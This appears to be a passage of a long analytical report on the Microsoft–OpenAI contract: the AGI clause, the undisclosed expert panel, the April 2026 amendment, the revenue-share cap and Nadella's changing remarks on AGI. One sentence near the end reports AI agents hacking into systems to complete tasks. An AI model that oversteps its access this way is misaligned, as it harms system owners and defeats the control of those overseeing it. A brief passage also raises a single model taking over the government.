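When Dylan Patel asked in the interview what level of access Microsoft had to OpenAI's programme to design its own chips, Nadella answered "All of it." He was not referring to OpenAI's models. Nadella then confirmed that consumer hardware was the only IP Microsoft did not get. This matched the announcement, although he did not mention that the rights to research IP would expire sooner than the rest.

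Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Microsoft's latest model ranked only 36th on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Nadella replied that it was a very small model, trained on about 15,000 chips to prove the team could do it. He did not want to spend computing power duplicating what OpenAI already supplied. But he promised "a world-class superintelligence team" and research towards "the next five, six, seven, eight breakthroughs" that superintelligence would need. The need for so many breakthroughs is compatible with his forecast to the analysts.

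Some people took Nadella's answer to an interview question about AI that learns on the job as evidence that he does not believe in AGI. Dwarkesh Patel imagined copies of one model working throughout the economy and pooling what they learned, so that the model could eventually do every job. Nadella conceded that if one model did this everywhere, it would be "game set match". But he expected several models to compete, with different ones ahead in different countries, industries and kinds of work.

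This prediction about the market does not imply that AGI is impossible. Several companies could each have a system that outperforms people at most work, and customers could still choose between them. The prediction suited Microsoft, which sells access to more than 11,000 models through Azure and would suffer if one supplier dominated the market.

Elsewhere in the interview, Nadella called AI perhaps the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution and hoped that 200 years of that change would happen in about 20. He avoided committing himself on AGI. When Dwarkesh Patel suggested that Nadella was cautious about the near term but thought Altman would be right in the end, Nadella neither accepted nor rejected this, and talked about how to budget for research computing.

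### The superintelligence team

Microsoft used its new freedom nine days after signing. On 6 November, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which Suleyman would lead. He described its goal as very advanced AI that stays under human control, preferably as systems for particular fields such as medicine. Karén Simonyan, who had come with him from Inflection, became the team's chief scientist.

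Coverage of the launch also gave more detail on the earlier restriction. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that the old contract barred AGI research and also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train, measured in computing power. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told them. Windows Report's *Mustafa Suleyman Says Microsoft Now Free to Chase AGI*, drawing on another interview with him, adds that the bar was to last until 2030 and had limited Microsoft to smaller models and to work on models after their initial training.

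Suleyman now spoke of a "best-of-both environment", in which Microsoft could build its own superintelligence and still work closely with OpenAI. He also told Goldman and Kahn that his division had been working towards "self-sufficiency" for about a year, so Microsoft had begun preparing to depend less on OpenAI well before the contract allowed it to pursue AGI. He estimated in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) that the team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, and until then Microsoft would still need OpenAI's.

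In his post, Suleyman rejected "narratives about a race to AGI". That position was convenient for a company that was starting late, and it was hard to reconcile with his remarks to Axios. There he called himself and his colleagues "accelerationists" and said that Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Suleyman accepted that developers would have to give up some capability to keep people in control. Albergotti thinks the concern is genuine, but points out that it also suits Microsoft's business, because companies want reliable AI more than superintelligence.

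Suleyman's post also said that many people see AGI as the point at which AI can match humans at "all tasks", a much higher bar than the charter's. He was explaining popular usage, not interpreting the contract, but Microsoft would have benefited if the panel had used the same definition.

### The nonprofit and the undisclosed panel

The agreement gave Microsoft rights to models made after AGI, which OpenAI had originally withheld on principle. OpenAI's for-profit company could now also sell those models for the benefit of its shareholders.

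The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had given up stronger control and a much larger financial interest in the restructuring, in exchange for "some measure of control" and a 26 percent stake. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the outcome was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had obtained 20 concessions, including a requirement that the company's directors put the mission ahead of shareholders in decisions about safety and security.

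One defence of the AGI terms is that OpenAI still made the declaration but had become a poor judge of whether it had reached AGI. It stood to save a fifth of its revenue by declaring AGI, so an outside check protected the public as well as Microsoft from a self-interested claim. This is a good argument for the panel, but it does not answer the objection about control. Under the new terms, declaring AGI would mainly have let OpenAI keep more of its revenue and sell through more clouds.

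Outsiders also cannot judge how good the check was. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* points out that the companies disclosed no clear definition of AGI, no criteria for the panel and no members. The announcement also does not explain who would appoint the panel or how long it could take. The length of the review mattered because Microsoft would have kept collecting its share of OpenAI's revenue while the experts deliberated. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in another joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged, but they still did not publish the definition.

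## The April 2026 amendment and Microsoft's position since

### The amended terms

The October terms lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Azure's main cloud competitor. The same day, Microsoft and OpenAI issued the joint statement that called the AGI terms unchanged, though most of it concerned Amazon. They said Microsoft would keep its exclusive licence and Azure would remain the only cloud for "stateless" API calls (requests a model answers without any memory of earlier ones), including any that came from OpenAI's work with Amazon. Microsoft would also keep receiving its share of OpenAI's revenue from other clouds.

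The API exclusivity had narrowed to "stateless" requests, which are handled without any memory of earlier ones. AI agents work through long tasks and have to keep track of what they have done, and by April Nadella was telling analysts that agents would become "the dominant workload". The exclusivity therefore probably covered a shrinking part of the market.

On 27 April the companies ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, in an announcement both published (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others and sell all its products on any cloud. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and new products appear there first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support them. Microsoft will no longer pay OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through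 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

### Whether the clause is gone

Willison took that last phrase to mean the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge concluded the same. The companies have not confirmed this. They did not mention AGI in the announcement, and the phrase applies only to the revenue share.

The inference is still strong. Under the October agreement, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, the revenue share and its rights to research IP. The amendment ended the exclusivity and separated the revenue share from AGI, so only the research IP rights could still depend on a declaration. If the October term on those rights survives, the expert panel still has a function. The compute thresholds may survive too.

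The companies said the amendment would "simplify" their partnership, and it would be odd to keep a panel of experts for one secondary right. Two days later, Nadella also told analysts that Microsoft had "all the IP rights" until 2032, which taken literally would include research IP. But he had also not mentioned the earlier expiry of the research IP rights in his November 2025 interview, so his wording is not a reliable guide to the contract.

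### If OpenAI declared AGI on 1 January 2027

To compare the three versions of the contract, suppose that OpenAI declares AGI on 1 January 2027 and that any panel the contract requires agrees immediately. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. At the reported rate of 20 percent, Microsoft's share would be $10 billion a year, assuming constant revenue and ignoring the cap.

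| | Original contract, with the reported 2023 changes | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI's board; for sufficient AGI, Microsoft must also agree | OpenAI declares and the panel verifies | Irrelevant to the revenue share; any role for the panel is undisclosed |
| Microsoft's access | Loses new technology, keeps pre-AGI technology | Keeps models and products through 2032, loses research IP | Keeps models and products through 2032; research IP undisclosed |
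| Exclusivity | None over the new technology | Ends | Ended in April 2026 |
| Revenue share | Effect of AGI unclear | Ends, a loss of about $10 billion a year | Continues at about $10 billion a year, until the cap or the end of 2030 |
| Microsoft's own AGI work | Barred, reportedly until 2030 | Allowed; compute thresholds appear to lift once OpenAI declares AGI | Apparently allowed; any thresholds undisclosed |

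An AGI declaration would have hurt Microsoft by far the most under the original contract, which would have left it with neither OpenAI's new models nor the right to build a replacement. Under the October agreement, the damage would have been mainly financial. Microsoft would have lost $40 billion by the end of 2030, or about $29 billion after counting its 27 percent share of what OpenAI saved. Some money might still have arrived after the declaration, because OpenAI had arranged in October to spread its payments over a longer period. Under the April amendment, a declaration would change very little that is publicly known.

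### The cap on OpenAI's payments

The companies did not publish the amount of the cap. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* puts it at $38 billion and adds that there was no cap before. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), an analyst's note on the second quarter, uses the same figure. The Business Chief article most likely describes the April deal, although its headline could suggest a later renegotiation. The rate, end date and independence from AGI it reports all match the April announcement, which already provided for a cap.

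At a 20 percent revenue share, OpenAI would reach the $38 billion cap after earning $190 billion in revenue. Even if OpenAI stopped growing, 20 percent of its revenue from 2027 to 2030 alone would exceed the cap. PitchBook expects OpenAI to reach it around 2028. If so, the protection against AGI matters for only about two years, because the payments would then end whether or not AGI had arrived.

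That makes the amendment puzzling, because Microsoft's chief executive had recently told analysts that AGI was not coming "anytime soon". If OpenAI's revenue averaged $100 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, the October terms would have brought Microsoft $80 billion, provided nobody verified AGI. The new terms would bring at most $38 billion. Microsoft had no reason to give up the other $42 billion as insurance against AGI if it was certain that AGI would not arrive by 2030.

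The revenue share was one part of a larger trade, in which Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI. PitchBook calculates that OpenAI cannot cover its costs before its infrastructure bills peak unless the revenue-share cap is in place. As a large shareholder and supplier, Microsoft had good reason to help OpenAI stay solvent, so the amendment doesn't show that Microsoft had secretly come to expect AGI.

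### How Microsoft presented the trade

Microsoft held its quarterly earnings call two days after the announcement. Kirk Materne of Evercore asked Hood what the new agreement changed financially, and asked Nadella whether it would help Microsoft diversify its models (Microsoft, 2026).

Nadella started with the licence, saying that Microsoft had a frontier model, "royalty free", until 2032, and that "we fully plan to exploit it". In licensing, "exploit" ordinarily means to make commercial use of a right. He then mentioned OpenAI's importance as a customer and Microsoft's equity. Hood said that the predictability of the revenue share through 2030 was "a real positive". Her remark was the closest either of them came to mentioning the AGI clause, which had been the main reason the payments were unpredictable, and neither mentioned the cap.

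Under the free licence, Microsoft still pays for the computing when Copilot answers a question with an OpenAI model, but it no longer owes OpenAI a share of the revenue. Hood told another analyst that this helped profit margins. Nadella gave examples of Microsoft adapting OpenAI's technology to cut costs further. One was Researcher, a Copilot agent in which the amount of reasoning now depends on how complicated the request is.

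Nadella was less specific in June, when Kevin Roose and Casey Newton interviewed him for the New York Times podcast Hard Fork. In the transcript, *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy* (2026), one of them asks what Microsoft got out of the revision. Nadella listed the stake in OpenAI, OpenAI's business as a customer, access to OpenAI's IP until 2032 and the freedom to build Microsoft's own. Microsoft already had all of these under the October agreement. He left out what it had gained in April, which was the end of its own payments to OpenAI and a revenue share that no longer depended on AGI.

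### Many suppliers

Without exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, Microsoft promoted the range of models it offered. On the April call, Nadella said that more than 10,000 customers had used more than one model on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, and that the number using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had doubled in a quarter. He said that in Excel he generates work with Anthropic's Opus and checks it with OpenAI's Codex. He wanted to "decouple the harness from the models". The harness is the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions, and a company that owns it can replace the model inside it.

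By September, Nadella was urging companies in general to use every model and depend on none. In an interview on the All-In podcast, he proposed a test for lock-in, which is whether a company's results collapse when it replaces its model. 林 (2026), *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*, gives a Chinese account of the interview.

Microsoft may not pass this test everywhere. Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* (2026) reports that, after the interview, no documentation could be found for using Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for delegated office tasks, with any models but Anthropic's. Microsoft had reduced its reliance on OpenAI partly by relying on Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

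Nadella's advice is sensible for customers and also good for Microsoft's business. He told All-In that open models restrain the makers of closed ones, much as Linux restrained Windows, and that companies building applications could not survive if the model makers took all the profit. Microsoft is one of the largest application builders, and it also rents out computing for everyone's models.

### Revenue from OpenAI

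Microsoft has found other models more easily than it has found another customer as large as OpenAI. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* puts Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at $24.1 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in June, or about 70 percent of its AI sales. That implies AI sales of about $34 billion, with only about $10 billion from all other customers.

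Microsoft depends on OpenAI for a modest share of its total revenue, about 7 percent of the more than $331 billion it reported for the year. But investors value Microsoft largely for its growth in AI. Newsquawk also raises the concern that, because Microsoft is both an investor in OpenAI and its supplier, some of the money it reports as AI revenue may have been its own.

OpenAI also accounts for a large part of Microsoft's backlog of orders. In April, Hood said that customers had ordered $627 billion of commercial work that Microsoft had not yet delivered. The total had grown by 99 percent in a year, but by only 26 percent without OpenAI. These figures imply that OpenAI's share was at least $230 billion, or more than a third.

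Microsoft also holds a stake in Anthropic, so if Anthropic takes business from OpenAI, Microsoft recovers part of the loss as a shareholder. Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* lists Microsoft's gains for the quarter to June as $3.4 billion on OpenAI and $3.2 billion on Anthropic.

### The MAI models

Microsoft's own models were the other alternative to OpenAI. In April, Nadella told analysts about two specialized models, MAI-Transcribe-1 for transcribing speech and MAI-Image-2 for generating images. The image model was already used in Bing and PowerPoint. He stressed efficiency, since each task Microsoft moved to its own model needed less computing.

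In June Microsoft launched a broader set of MAI models at Build, its developer conference. Nadella told Hard Fork that the company had trained them "from the ground up" and called the result a "pure lineage model", apparently meaning that it was not derived from anyone else's model. Even if the October 2025 compute thresholds are still in force, they do not limit the size of such a model.

Fortune (2026) described both Microsoft and OpenAI that month as trying to catch up with Google, Anthropic and others. When the Hard Fork hosts asked whether Microsoft wanted to make the best model in the world, Nadella said that the "real goal" was to get everyone to the frontier. Microsoft would supply a base model that could reason and act as an agent, and each company would train it further on its own data and keep the result. He said customers should be able to replace Microsoft's model with any other.

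This is a sensible strategy for a company whose models are behind the best, because it makes the leader's advantage matter less. It is also more modest than the superintelligence research he had promised in November 2025. The two aims are compatible, but the models Microsoft had released by summer 2026 served the more modest one.

### Nadella on AGI after the amendment

The amendment removed most of Microsoft's financial reason to be sceptical about AGI, though a small one may remain if research IP still depends on the panel. Microsoft also has an incentive to encourage optimism about AGI, because that raises the value of its stake in OpenAI. Nadella's statements since the amendment are therefore better evidence of what he believes than his earlier ones.

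Near the start of the June interview, Nadella said that boasting about a model while the economy grew at 2 percent was "not going to end well". The hosts later reminded him of his growth test and asked whether any recent acceleration made it seem more achievable. According to the transcript site's summary, 10 percent growth was still his benchmark for AGI, and it would come only when the value of an additional token, the unit of text in which AI companies measure usage, matched its cost. IT之家's *微软CEO纳德拉：AGI并非终点，无脑烧钱撑不起AI未来* (2026) adds that he acknowledged great progress in programming but did not think AI would be humanity's last invention.

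This is fairly good evidence that Nadella was sincere about the growth test, since he kept to it after he no longer stood to gain from it under the contract. It is not conclusive, because the hosts had raised the subject and it would have been awkward to disown a famous remark in front of a live audience. The test also still suits Microsoft's business of selling AI to companies in every industry.

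Some AI agents had hacked into systems to complete their tasks, and on All-In in September he treated this as a software fault. If a database loses data, he said, its developers have to stop and fix it, and AI laboratories should do the same. He wanted strict testing, including by independent organizations, but saw no need to treat the systems as mysterious or humanlike.

Nadella sounded different in November, at a round table at Ignite, another Microsoft conference. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) quotes The Verge's report of the event. "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Nadella applied the term to himself in a limited sense, saying he was interested in how "the political economy" would organize itself around AGI. He then described a future in which one model learns from everything it sees and its owner can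 enter any industry. "It can take over the government," he said. He said that if only one firm remained, "then it's over, right? For all of us."

He had discussed the same possibility with Dwarkesh Patel a year earlier, but he thought it unlikely then and worried more about the companies that make models. Windows Central quotes him as saying they risked a "winner's curse", in which a company does all the hard work and its innovation is "one copy away from being commoditized".

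These two fears rest on opposite assumptions. No firm can dominate for long if competitors can copy a model's abilities, but if a model improves with use, the leader gets more users, learns more from them and moves further ahead. In November Nadella stated this as a condition, "if intelligence has network effects", and did not say whether he thought it was true. He also did not give a date for AGI or say that current systems were close to it.

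The change of emphasis probably has more to do with competition from Anthropic than with the end of the AGI clause. Nadella gave his warning after a question about Anthropic's new office products, which compete with Microsoft's most profitable software, and he told the reporter that "you are also going to somehow be some affiliate of Anthropic". Describing models as easy to copy had helped Microsoft a year earlier, but once a model maker was competing for its office customers, it helped to describe a dominant model as a danger to democracy. The danger could be real, and Nadella may well believe in it, but his statements about AGI still matched Microsoft's interests after the clause had apparently gone.

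In December Nadella returned to costs in an essay, advising companies to ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" before choosing a model (Constantin, 2026, *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*). According to Constantin, Nadella thinks AI is already capable enough for much office work, a claim that falls well short of the charter's definition of AGI. Still, under the original contract, OpenAI's lawyers could have quoted the remark against Microsoft in a dispute over whether AGI had arrived.
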